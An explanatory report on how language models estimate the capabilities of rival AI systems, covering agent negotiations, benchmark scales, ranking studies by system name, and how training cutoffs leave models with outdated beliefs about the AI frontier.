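# How language models estimate the capabilities of rival AI systems and opponents

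## What it means for a model to estimate a rival's strength

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes new text. Companies increasingly run these models as agents that act for a person or a firm, sending offers or approving payments with little human involvement between steps. As more firms do this, agents meet other agents, and how an agent should treat another depends partly on how capable the other is. Chess players and litigants face the same problem with human opponents, but a language model's knowledge of other AI systems stops at a fixed date, while developers keep releasing new ones.

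Suppose a manufacturer has withheld $100,000 from a supplier's invoice because the goods came late, and both companies have handed the dispute to AI agents. Services of this kind already exist. *Startup Causa Prima raises $20 million to tackle billing disputes* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a platform on which the agents of buyers and suppliers sort out payments with each other, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) notes that Walmart uses agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. In this example, the manufacturer's agent runs on GPT-6 Astra and the supplier's runs on Claude Opus 5.5. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported Astra's debut on September 3, 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same month. Astra's knowledge ends on April 30, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so its training data contains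 no test results or reviews of the released Opus 5.5. The supplier's agent offers to split the money evenly. Astra can accept, or it can keep arguing, which takes both companies time and may end in full payment or none.

Three quantities are relevant to that choice: Astra's estimate of its own strength, its estimate of the rival's strength, and the strength gap, which is its own strength minus the rival's. A large positive gap favours pressing the claim, and a gap near or below zero favours the even split.

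### Does the rival's strength matter?

Among one developer's models, a stronger agent tends to get the better deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage, and participants rated the deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic does not report how the agents assessed each other.

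More capable models do not always bargain better against models from other developers. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew the level of demand and the seller did not. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer captured 37.9% of the gains from trade, and the weaker GPT-5-mini captured 35.2%. But Alibaba's highly capable flagship Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other developers' flagships, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Instructions mattered more than capability or developer. The degree of patience that the prompts assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced.

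Strength in a dispute is narrower than general capability. Astra could know Claude Opus 5.5's exact test scores and still misjudge how hard it will bargain. General capability is still a sensible starting point, since a model that cannot understand a contract will argue about it badly. But general capability should count for less in the estimate when the two agents come from different developers.

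### Why the rival is missing from the training data

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it better predicts each next piece of text. They then use examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant, a stage called post-training. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists the training data for Claude Opus 5.5 as public material from online sources, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic text generated by other models. What the model can recall about other AI systems comes from material like this, which includes launch announcements, published scores and online arguments about which system is best.

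Developers must stop collecting training data before a model's release so that they can filter the data, train the model and test it. The training cutoff is the date when, by the developer's account, the data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, and its *Claude Opus 5* page gives May and July 24. These models were therefore about two to five months out of date at release, and the gap keeps growing because ordinary use does not change a model's weights. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 in service until at least June 9, 2027, when its data will be more than sixteen months old. That is a long time in this field. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that GPT-4 topped its capability index for about a year from March 2023 and that no model since has held the top for much more than three months.

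After training, a model gets new facts through its context, the text it is given during a conversation. A developer or customer can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of that text. The system prompt may contain the model's name, the date and the client's wishes. For Project Deal, Anthropic wrote one for each participant from a short interview. These instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political requests, the model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on the company's own website, where Anthropic uses the system prompt to ask for even-handedness. In the billing dispute, the manufacturer could put the name and test scores of the supplier's model in Astra's system prompt, or let Astra search the web for them. If the manufacturer does neither,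 Astra must rely on what it learned up to April and on what the other agent does.

### Scales for measuring strength

Judging whether an estimate is wrong requires something to compare it with. The most common choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Benchmarks have a limited range. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that questions of roughly equal difficulty separate systems well near that difficulty and poorly elsewhere, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range but with more noise.

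Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into a formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between C and D, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, one more unit of capability raises that score to 73%, but going from three units above the difficulty to four raises it only from 95% to 98%. Two systems that score 95% and 98% may therefore differ as much in capability as two that score 50% and 73%.

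Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks cover overlapping sets of models, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a growing collection of results. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two numbers are arbitrary, the scale has no maximum, and only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

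Ho and colleagues accept that a single number leaves things out. In their data, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

An Elo rating is calculated from the results of contests between pairs of players, so it needs no marking scheme. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and an upset moves more points than an expected result. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64% (a draw counts as half a win), and a lead of 200 to about 76%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, classes Elo as a paired-comparison system, separate from item response theory, the approach to test scoring that the ECI formula resembles. An Elo gap is already a forecast of who will win, at least in the game that produced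 the ratings, whereas someone still has to work out how much a five-point ECI lead in general capability would help in, for example, a dispute over an invoice.

### How errors combine in the strength gap

The signed error of an estimate is the estimated strength minus the true strength, so it is negative when the estimator underrates a rival. The error in the estimated gap between the estimator's strength and the rival's is the signed error about itself minus the signed error about the rival.

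Suppose Claude Fable 5 faces GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, after Fable 5's cutoff. Epoch AI scores the two at 161.0 and 161.3, so they are practically equal. The table compares these scores, treated as the true values, with two invented pairs of estimates.

| | Own strength | Rival's strength | Strength gap | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scores | 161.0 | 161.3 | −0.3 | |
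| Both estimates 10 points too low | 151.0 | 151.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Own 2.5 too high, rival's 2.5 too low | 163.5 | 158.8 | +4.7 | +5.0 |

In the middle row, Fable 5 gets both scores badly wrong, placing both models near the level of GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025. But the gap between the two estimates is exactly right, so an agent that decided by the gap would decide correctly. The errors in the bottom row are much smaller, and both estimates fall inside Epoch AI's confidence intervals, so anyone who checked either number alone would probably accept it. Together, the errors turn an even match into a lead of nearly five points, close to the difference that once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

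A model deciding whether to press a claim compares its own strength with its rival's, so the size of an error matters less than whether its cause affects both estimates. Old information can lower both, if the model takes itself for one of its predecessors and its rival for a system of the same period. Favouritism towards itself would raise its estimate of itself relative to its estimate of the rival. An experiment that measures only what a model thinks of its rivals therefore cannot settle whether the model will press its claims too often, because it leaves out the model's estimate of itself. For other decisions, the rival's level matters by itself. Being equally wrong about its own ability doesn't help an agent that is choosing a system to hand a task to, or guarding against one that might find a loophole in a contract.

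### Stated numbers, rankings and moves

Researchers can get at a model's estimate in three ways, and the answers need not agree.

The most direct way to find out how strong a model thinks a rival is is to ask for a number. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 what fraction of a benchmark's questions a named system would answer correctly. Another way is to have the model rank named systems, or to derive a ranking from its numbers, and count how many pairs are in the right order. A third is to watch the model play a game and infer what it assumed about its opponent. For example, a chess player who sets a trap that loses a pawn if the opponent sees it is betting that the opponent will miss it, whatever the player has said about the opponent's talent.

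A model can rank rival systems correctly while misjudging their scores. Suppose three systems score 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and a model guesses 40%, 50% and 60%. The ranking is perfect, but the model has underrated every system by 30 points. These guesses would still get a perfect score on one of the measures that Shan and colleagues use, the share of the differences between systems that the estimates explain, because that measure removes the average error before scoring the rest. A model can also estimate the scores of close rivals almost correctly but rank them wrongly, as when it guesses 82% and 80% for systems that score 80% and 81%. A model's skill at ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether it underrates rivals in general.

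A model's estimate of its opponent is harder to infer from its moves than from its answers to direct questions. A question about GPT-5.5 Pro's ability can lead the model to draw on what people have written about that system, whereas a counteroffer in a negotiation may draw on what people have written about haggling, and nothing in training guarantees that the two match. The model may not form any estimate of its opponent while it plays. A tough move can also have causes unrelated to the opponent. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience assigned in the prompt had the largest effect on the split, so an observer who took stubbornness as contempt for the other side would often have been wrong. To infer from a move what the model assumes about its opponent, an experimenter has to hold the payoffs and instructions fixed and change only what the model learns about that opponent. The effort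 is worthwhile because in the billing dispute it is Astra's next move that costs or saves money.

### Mutual optimism

Two sides are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. If the manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent each believe they will probably win, at least one of them is mistaken, and each may refuse a settlement that would have left both companies better off than a long dispute, depending partly on what the dispute would cost. Scholars of war use mutual optimism to explain why states fight when a bargain would have spared both of them the losses, and it requires no malice on either side. The two agents in the billing dispute could easily become mutually optimistic because each model is newer than anything in the other's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 has a training cutoff of June 2026, as Shan and colleagues report,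 and Astra came out in September. If each judges itself correctly but assumes its rival is like the older systems it read about, both will expect to win. If each also assumes that it is itself like those older systems, the errors may cancel, and the agents are more likely to agree to the even split.

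## How well models rank AI systems by name

An agent often learns a rival's name before anything else about it. Shan and colleagues measured how well language models can judge AI systems from their names alone. When given two systems released before the models' training cutoffs, three leading models picked the one with the higher benchmark score more than three-quarters of the time. The models were less accurate on later systems, and the published results don't show whether they underrate those systems.

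### How the experiment worked

AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes the contest for which Shan and colleagues built their method. Each entry is a program that predicts whether an AI system will answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. The program receives the system's name, provider, release date, reasoning effort and the name of its harness (the software that passes tasks to the model). It can then see up to 31 of the system's graded answers. AIMS grades the predictions by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a program that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

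Half of the final mark depends on predictions made after zero, one or three graded answers, so a good first guess is valuable. Shan and colleagues obtained this guess by asking Claude Opus 5.5 what fraction of the benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. Their prompt described the system and gave up to eight sample questions. For scale, it also gave eight solved examples, each with questions from a public benchmark, a system and that system's measured accuracy. The prompt did not name the target benchmark, and it included a result from that benchmark only when the target was one of the eight that supplied the solved examples. Shan and colleagues left those eight out of their main accuracy tests.

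A case is one system on one benchmark. The tests use 277 cases from 24 competition benchmarks and 757 cases from 49 benchmarks that the team downloaded after its final entry. The newer set is the fairer test because most of the competition benchmarks had already influenced the design of the method.

### How many answers is an estimate worth?

One of their measures converts an estimate's accuracy into graded answers. Suppose an observer ignores the name, watches a system answer n questions, counts k correct answers and estimates the system's accuracy as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This rule starts at 50% and moves toward the observed share as n grows. If m is Claude's estimate and a is the true accuracy, the estimate is worth n* answers:

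n* = min { n : E[((k + 1)/(n + 2) − a)²] ≤ E[(m − a)²] }

E is the average over the cases in a set and over the random draw of questions. n* is the smallest number of answers the observer needs to do at least as well as Claude. For example, if a system's true accuracy is 70%, an observer with no answers guesses 50% and misses by 20 points. After four answers, the observer's root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, is about 17 points.

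Those figures happen to be close to the real results on the 277 competition cases. There, a constant guess of 50% had an error of 20 points and Claude's estimate had an error of 17, which made the estimate worth four answers. The value of four is rough, with a 90% interval from zero to ten. On the first 400 of the new cases, Claude's error was 13 points, compared with 25 for the constant guess, and its estimate was worth eight answers.

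A head start of four to eight answers does not last long, so a system's name is much less useful to a predictor that can see the system's answers. In simulated contests, Shan and colleagues started the same predictor from 50%, from Claude's estimate and from the system's true accuracy, and after about seven answers all three versions had almost the same error. In trial runs of the real contest, the estimate lowered the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.199 and helped in 33 of 39 cases. But on eight benchmarks not used in development, it made no measurable difference overall and made the predictions worse on three. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry that uses no language model. It starts from a weak assumption based on public results and updates it as answers arrive. It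 scored 0.188 overall, 24.6% better than a constant guess of 50%.

### The share of differences explained

Their other measure, K, is the share of the true differences between systems that the estimates explain. For a single benchmark,

K = 1 − Var(e) / (r × Var(a))

Here a stands for the systems' true accuracies, and e for the errors of the estimates minus their average. Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The factor r is the benchmark's reliability, calculated by comparing the systems' scores on two halves of the questions. It is 1 if the halves agree perfectly and lower if chance has affected the scores.

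These invented estimates for four systems show how the formula works:

| System | True accuracy | Estimate | Error | Error minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | −15 | +5 |
| B | 60% | 40% | −20 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 55% | −15 | +5 |
| D | 80% | 50% | −30 | −10 |

The average error is −20 points. The last column has a variance of 37.5, and the true accuracies have a variance of 125. If r is 0.9, K is 1 − 37.5/(0.9 × 125), or 67%. Ordering accuracy is the share of pairs in which the estimator picks the higher-scoring system, and chance is 50%. Here it is 83%, or five pairs out of six, because only C and D are in the wrong order. Both results look respectable even though the estimator underrated every system, including the best one by 30 points. Adding 20 points to every estimate would remove the average error without changing K or the ordering accuracy.

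### Systems from before the cutoff

On seven benchmarks with at least 25 measured systems each, Claude's estimates had a K of 50 to 89%. The systems all came out before March 2026 and the benchmarks by April, while Claude Opus 5.5's training data runs to June, so that data may include some of these scores. To check for this, Shan and colleagues added the benchmark's name to the prompt in 71 cases, and the error fell only slightly, from 14.1 points to 13.6. If Claude were recalling published results, the name should have helped more. But the sample questions may already have identified the benchmark, and Shan and colleagues accept that the test is inconclusive.

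Models from other developers do about as well. Shan and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 for 357 cases, containing 4,181 pairs of systems, that predate all three models' cutoffs. Each model ordered 77 to 80% of the pairs correctly, whereas a rule that always picks the newer system got 64%. Benchmarks with many systems contribute most of the pairs. When every benchmark counts equally, the models got 71 to 75% and the rule got 63%.

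Smaller models can be less accurate. On the 71 cases, Claude Haiku 5.5's error was 18.5 points, not far below the 21.7 points from guessing the same value every time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had errors of about 14 points. A company that saves money by using Haiku to negotiate may therefore also get a negotiator that estimates its opponent's capabilities less accurately.

Nearly all of Claude's skill at ranking systems depends on the name. On 666 cases, with the same sample questions in every prompt, Opus 5.5 ordered 82.0% of the pairs correctly when given each system's full description and 81.7% when given only the name. Hiding the name, provider and release date in the 71 cases raised its error to 21.1 points, almost as high as the error from the constant guess.

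Some of the information in a system's name comes from naming conventions. "Mini" suggests a small model and "pro" a large one, and a higher version number usually means a later and better system. To test how well these clues predict rank, Shan and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical formula, to the parameter count, tier words and version in each name, along with the provider and release date. It ordered 74.4% of the pairs correctly. Claude did 7 percentage points better with the name alone, even though the regression had been fitted using other systems' scores. Claude must therefore be using information about particular systems, or about how developers name them, that the regression lacks.

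A weaker model can rely on a name when it shouldn't. In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*, Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini assign image tasks to 26 specialised models without seeing how popular each one was. To find objects in pictures, it almost always chose DETR-R-101, reasoning that it performs better than DETR-R-50. Nothing in the descriptions supported that, but GPT-4o-mini's selections scored 71.1, close to the 71.3 scored by a selector with measured performance data. For questions about pictures, the gap was larger, at 40.6 to 52.5. The study tested a small, older model on specialised systems that attract far less public discussion than Claude or GPT, so its result doesn't contradict the one for Opus 5.5. It suggests that a model's confidence in a choice is a poor guide to how much the model knows.

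Opus 5.5's estimates also partly reflect what each system is good at. Shan and colleagues first predicted each system's accuracy from two general factors fitted to its scores on other benchmarks. Adding Opus 5.5's estimate removed 42% of the remaining squared error. The factors explained only 22% of the differences between systems, so some of that reduction may just reflect general ability that they failed to capture. With better factors from Epoch AI's table of scores, the reduction was 32%.

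Claude is much worse at judging which questions are hard than at judging which systems are strong. On four of five large benchmarks, Opus 5.5's estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was a test of factual recall. An agent like this could tell that its opponent is strong but have little idea which argument the opponent will get wrong.

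### Real names and anonymous ones

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how much names help an estimator that also has real scores. They collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, then repeatedly hid half of each model's scores. For each hidden score, they picked the five models whose other results were most similar to those of the model being estimated, and showed GPT-5.5 how those five scored on the same benchmark.

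GPT-5.5's median error was 3.5 points with real names in the prompt. It rose to 4.7 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos replaced the names of models and benchmarks with anonymous labels, so including the names reduced the error by about a quarter. The error without names was about the same as that of BenchPress (4.63 points), their statistical method for filling gaps in the table, which never uses names. Some of the improvement may come from the benchmarks' names, which indicate what a test measures, and some may come from scores GPT-5.5 had memorised.

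An error of 3.5 points is far smaller than any that Shan and colleagues report, but the results are not comparable because GPT-5.5 was given other systems' scores as examples. An estimator that sees five similar systems score around 80% on a benchmark is unlikely to guess 50% for the sixth. It can start from those scores and use the name only to adjust its guess. The experiment therefore can't show what score GPT-5.5 would estimate from a name alone, as an agent would have to if it knew only its rival's name.

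BenchPress also shows that ordering accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Its predictions put 83.8% of all pairs in the right order, but 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Rivals at the frontier tend to have similar scores, so a model that correctly orders 80% of pairs in a collection that includes old and small systems may do considerably worse on the comparisons an agent in a serious dispute would need.

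### Systems released after the cutoff

Shan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on systems released before its June 2024 training cutoff and on the many released after it. They compared its rankings with the release-date rule, which always picks the newer system in a pair. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than the rule's for systems released before the cutoff, but 4 points lower for those released afterwards.

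They then tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on Epoch AI's public scores for 44 systems released after both models' cutoffs. In this test, the prompt named the benchmark but gave no sample questions. The table shows each model's lead over the release-date rule, in percentage points.

| Estimator | Weighting | Before its cutoff | After its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | each pair once | +16 | −7 |
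| GPT-4.1 | each pair once | +14 | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 | each benchmark once | +21 | −4 |
| Opus 5.5, neutral system prompt | each benchmark once | +16 | +8 |
| Opus 5.5, default system prompt | each benchmark once | +14 | +10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, default system prompt | each benchmark once | +10 | +7 |

The lead shrinks in every row, but the size of the drop is much less certain because it depends on choices that have little to do with the models' knowledge. GPT-4.1 loses 25 points if every benchmark counts equally and 11 if every pair does. Opus 5.5 loses 8 points with a short neutral system prompt and 4 with the default one.

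Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the drop. The regression on names, providers and dates lost about as much accuracy on the newer systems as Opus 5.5 did. It doesn't use news about AI, so the lack of news after June can't explain its loss. These clues must have become less informative. On the newer systems, Opus 5.5 beat the regression by only 3 points, and the 90% interval reaches zero. The newer systems still differ enough to be ranked, since their published scores on other benchmarks put 83% of the pairs in the right order.

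Opus 5.5's remaining 8-point lead over the release-date rule comes from ranking Anthropic and OpenAI systems against those of other developers. Within each of these two groups, Opus 5.5 did no better than the release dates. It seems to be using a rather crude rule of thumb about which companies build the strongest models. This rule of thumb worked on these 44 systems but would fail once another developer took the lead. Because it improved the ranking here, it is not in itself evidence that Claude favours its own maker. Shan and colleagues chose to split the results by developer after seeing the first ones, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

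Suppose the supplier's agent in the billing dispute, which runs on Opus 5.5, is estimating whether the newer GPT-6 Astra is stronger than some other recent OpenAI or Anthropic model. On this evidence, the name "GPT-6 Astra" would help it no more than the release date would. A few test scores would help more. For each of 27 systems, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to older models, then used it to predict the system's test scores from a few known ones. The typical error was 9.2 points when BenchPress was given one score, 4.8 points with five scores and 2.6 points with ten.

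### Familiar systems on new tasks

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied cases where the rival is familiar but the task is new. From research papers, they gathered 2,290 benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older systems about which much had been written. They described each benchmark and its set-up without giving its name or any results, and asked other models to predict the score.

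GPT-5 was a mediocre forecaster by absolute standards, but it forecast new results about as well as old ones. Its average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for results from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Guessing the average score every time gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students in the field had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. Letting GPT-5 search for related papers reduced its error only to 14.0 points.

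Shan and colleagues got a less encouraging result on eight benchmarks released after Opus 5.5's cutoff. Opus 5.5's share of correctly ordered pairs was only 2 points higher than the release-date rule's, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues told GPT-5 in detail how each task worked, whereas Shan and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the name of a benchmark it could not have read about and no sample questions. Park and colleagues' pairwise test also measures a different ability, predicting which part of a benchmark a given system will do worse on. A model could do that well without being able to tell a strong system from a weak one.

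Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In 34, the forecast stayed too close to the score expected from random guessing, which would usually make it too low. In another 32, the forecaster underestimated how mistakes build up over a task with several steps, which would make the forecast too high. Errors in opposite directions can offset each other and leave little overall bias, but the headline figures are absolute errors, so they do not show whether that happened.

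### Do the estimates run too low?

Neither ordering accuracy nor K can show whether Claude underrates newer systems, as the example of the four invented systems shows. The after-cutoff tests also compare the newer systems only with one another. A model could rate all of them 20 points too low, placing them below older systems they had overtaken, without lowering its score on these tests.

The root-mean-square error includes errors of level, but squaring the errors removes their sign. The average signed error can't be larger than the root-mean-square error, so on the first 400 new cases, which mostly involve systems from before the cutoff, Claude's estimates were at most 13 points too low or too high on average. The limit is much looser for newer systems. In a pilot by Shan and colleagues on 13 cases with systems released from June 2026 onward, Opus 5.5's error was 30 points, barely better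 than the 32 points of a constant guess. The pilot is very small, and its result would fit either an estimator that rates new systems far too low or one that misses widely in both directions.

Studies of other kinds of forecasting do report the direction of models' errors. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to date scientific advances that happened after their cutoffs. All six dated the advances too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and GPT-4o by almost 36 months. A model that underestimates the pace of progress might well underrate newer AI systems. But the choice of events favours this result. GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, and every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026, so any date it gives after its cutoff can be at most seven months too early, with no limit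 on how late it can be.

The 1,514 accuracy forecasts that Shan and colleagues released would allow a similar calculation for AI systems, but mostly for old ones. The calculation subtracts the true accuracies from the forecasts and averages the differences. The true accuracies are in AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million responses from 781 AI subjects on 270 benchmarks, and researchers need permission to use it. Of the 757 forecasts on new benchmarks, 666 concern systems known to have been released before March 2026, and the other 91 concern systems that either came later or lack an exact release date. Shan and colleagues did not release the analysis of the 44 after-cutoff systems.

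Since Epoch AI's scores are public, a researcher could fill that gap by asking Opus 5.5 about those 44 systems again and keeping the sign of each error. The calculation should use Claude's raw answers, because the contest program moves every estimate a quarter of the way toward 50% before using it. This turns a correct estimate of 90% into 80%, so Claude would seem to underrate strong systems even if its answers were perfect.

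## Training cutoffs and beliefs about the newest systems

A language model that has read nothing about the latest AI systems can still know that its information is old and that newer systems must exist, so it can allow for the progress it has missed. The frontier is the strongest AI systems in existence at a given date, and a model has a stale frontier belief if it assumes that the strongest systems in its training data are still the frontier. Such a model has no reason to allow for more recent progress.

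### How a model falls behind

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff as April 30, 2026, and released the model on September 3. Even if Astra had learned its training data perfectly, it would have known the frontier only as it stood at the cutoff. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* lists 20 models that were current in September, and 12 of them, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, came out between the cutoff and Astra's release.

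The cloud service Amazon Bedrock will keep OpenAI's original Astra model available until at least September 8, 2027, sixteen months after its training data ends. OpenAI has already replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on November 17, 2026, eleven weeks after the original, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support.

The table shows the age of the training data for Astra and three Claude models at release and at the end of service. The Claude dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, *Models overview* and *Model deprecations*.

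| Model | Data ends | Release | Delay at release | End of service | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 2 months | November 30, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months | September 8, 2027 or later | at least 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months | September 1, 2027 or later | at least 14 months |
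| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months | November 9, 2027 or later | at least 16 months |

A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same training cutoff, so its knowledge was ten weeks more out of date at release than Fable 5.1's had been.

Old models also stay in use beside new ones. Anthropic lists 16 active Claude models, whose training data ends between July 2025 and June 2026. Two agents that run on the same company's models may therefore differ by almost a year in the newest AI systems their training data covers.

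### The thin months before the cutoff

The newest AI systems in a model's training data get the least coverage, because people keep writing about a system for as long as they use it. A system released two years before the training cutoff may appear in thousands of reviews, tutorials and arguments, while one released two weeks before it may appear in little more than its launch announcement.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year follows the word "In" in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models. The pretraining data runs to 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. History and biography probably account for part of that, and the count does not single out text about AI. It does show how far the bulk of a model's reading can lie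 from the end of its data.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem by publishing a reliable knowledge cutoff alongside the training cutoff for some models. This second date marks the end of the period that the model knows best. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* put Claude Sonnet 4.5's training cutoff at July 2025 and its reliable knowledge cutoff at January 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two dates also appear separately in different documents. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025, while the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives February 2025.

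Anthropic states January 2026 for both dates for Claude Fable 5, and June 2026 for both for Fable 5.1. The two dates may match because Anthropic found more text about the final months, or only because it changed how it sets the reliable date. Claude Opus 5's answers in the roundtable described below suggest that a model's knowledge of AI systems can still end well before its stated cutoff.

### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

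The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model shows working knowledge of a subject. The idea comes from *Dated Data* (2024) by Cheng, Marone and colleagues. According to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), they collected successive versions of the same documents and measured how well a model predicted each one. A model that predicts an old version better than a recent one has probably learned mostly from the old one. They found that effective cutoffs differ from reported ones because fresh web crawls contain many old pages, and because software that removes near-duplicate text can discard the newer version of a page and keep the older.

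The gap can be several years. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this measurement on the larger of two OLMo 2 models, which has data to December 2023, and got September 2018. They count the difference as an error because they wanted to recover the date when the data stops. For someone who wants to know what the model can recall, September 2018 may be the correct effective cutoff for those documents.

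Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured training cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* by asking models questions about the news. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events between 2021 and 2025, such as when an actor died. They told each model to answer or write "I don't know". The language model that had drafted the questions also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. An algorithm then looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped. They also recorded the cutoff stated by the developer and the date the model itself gave.

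| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

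GPT-4o is the only model in the table for which all three dates agree. Grok-4's knowledge of the news extended to late 2024, matching its developer's stated cutoff, but the cutoff it reported was a year earlier. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reported a cutoff of September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped off. That is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the first widely used chatbot models, so GPT-OSS-120B may have repeated training text about older systems. An agent estimating how out of date it is should not rely on the cutoff it recalls.

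Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 until February 2023 to 0.93 until December 2024, and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of an early phase of training. But at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training at the same time. The questions may become harder at that point, or the news text that all the developers collect may become scarcer. Grok-4 has no drop there, so harder questions cannot be the whole explanation.

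These cutoffs are for general news, taken from outlets such as the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A model's effective cutoff for knowledge of AI systems could be earlier or later. The launch of a major chatbot gets wide coverage, but test scores and user reports of its capabilities take longer to accumulate.

### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

A system prompt often contains today's date, from which a model could infer that its knowledge is old. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect of including the date by measuring a model's estimate of the current year in two ways.

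The first measure uses verb tense. van Adrichem and colleagues gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. If the model favours "was", it treats 1960 as past. They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and defined the implied year as

implied year = min { y : P(past | y) < P(present or future | y) }

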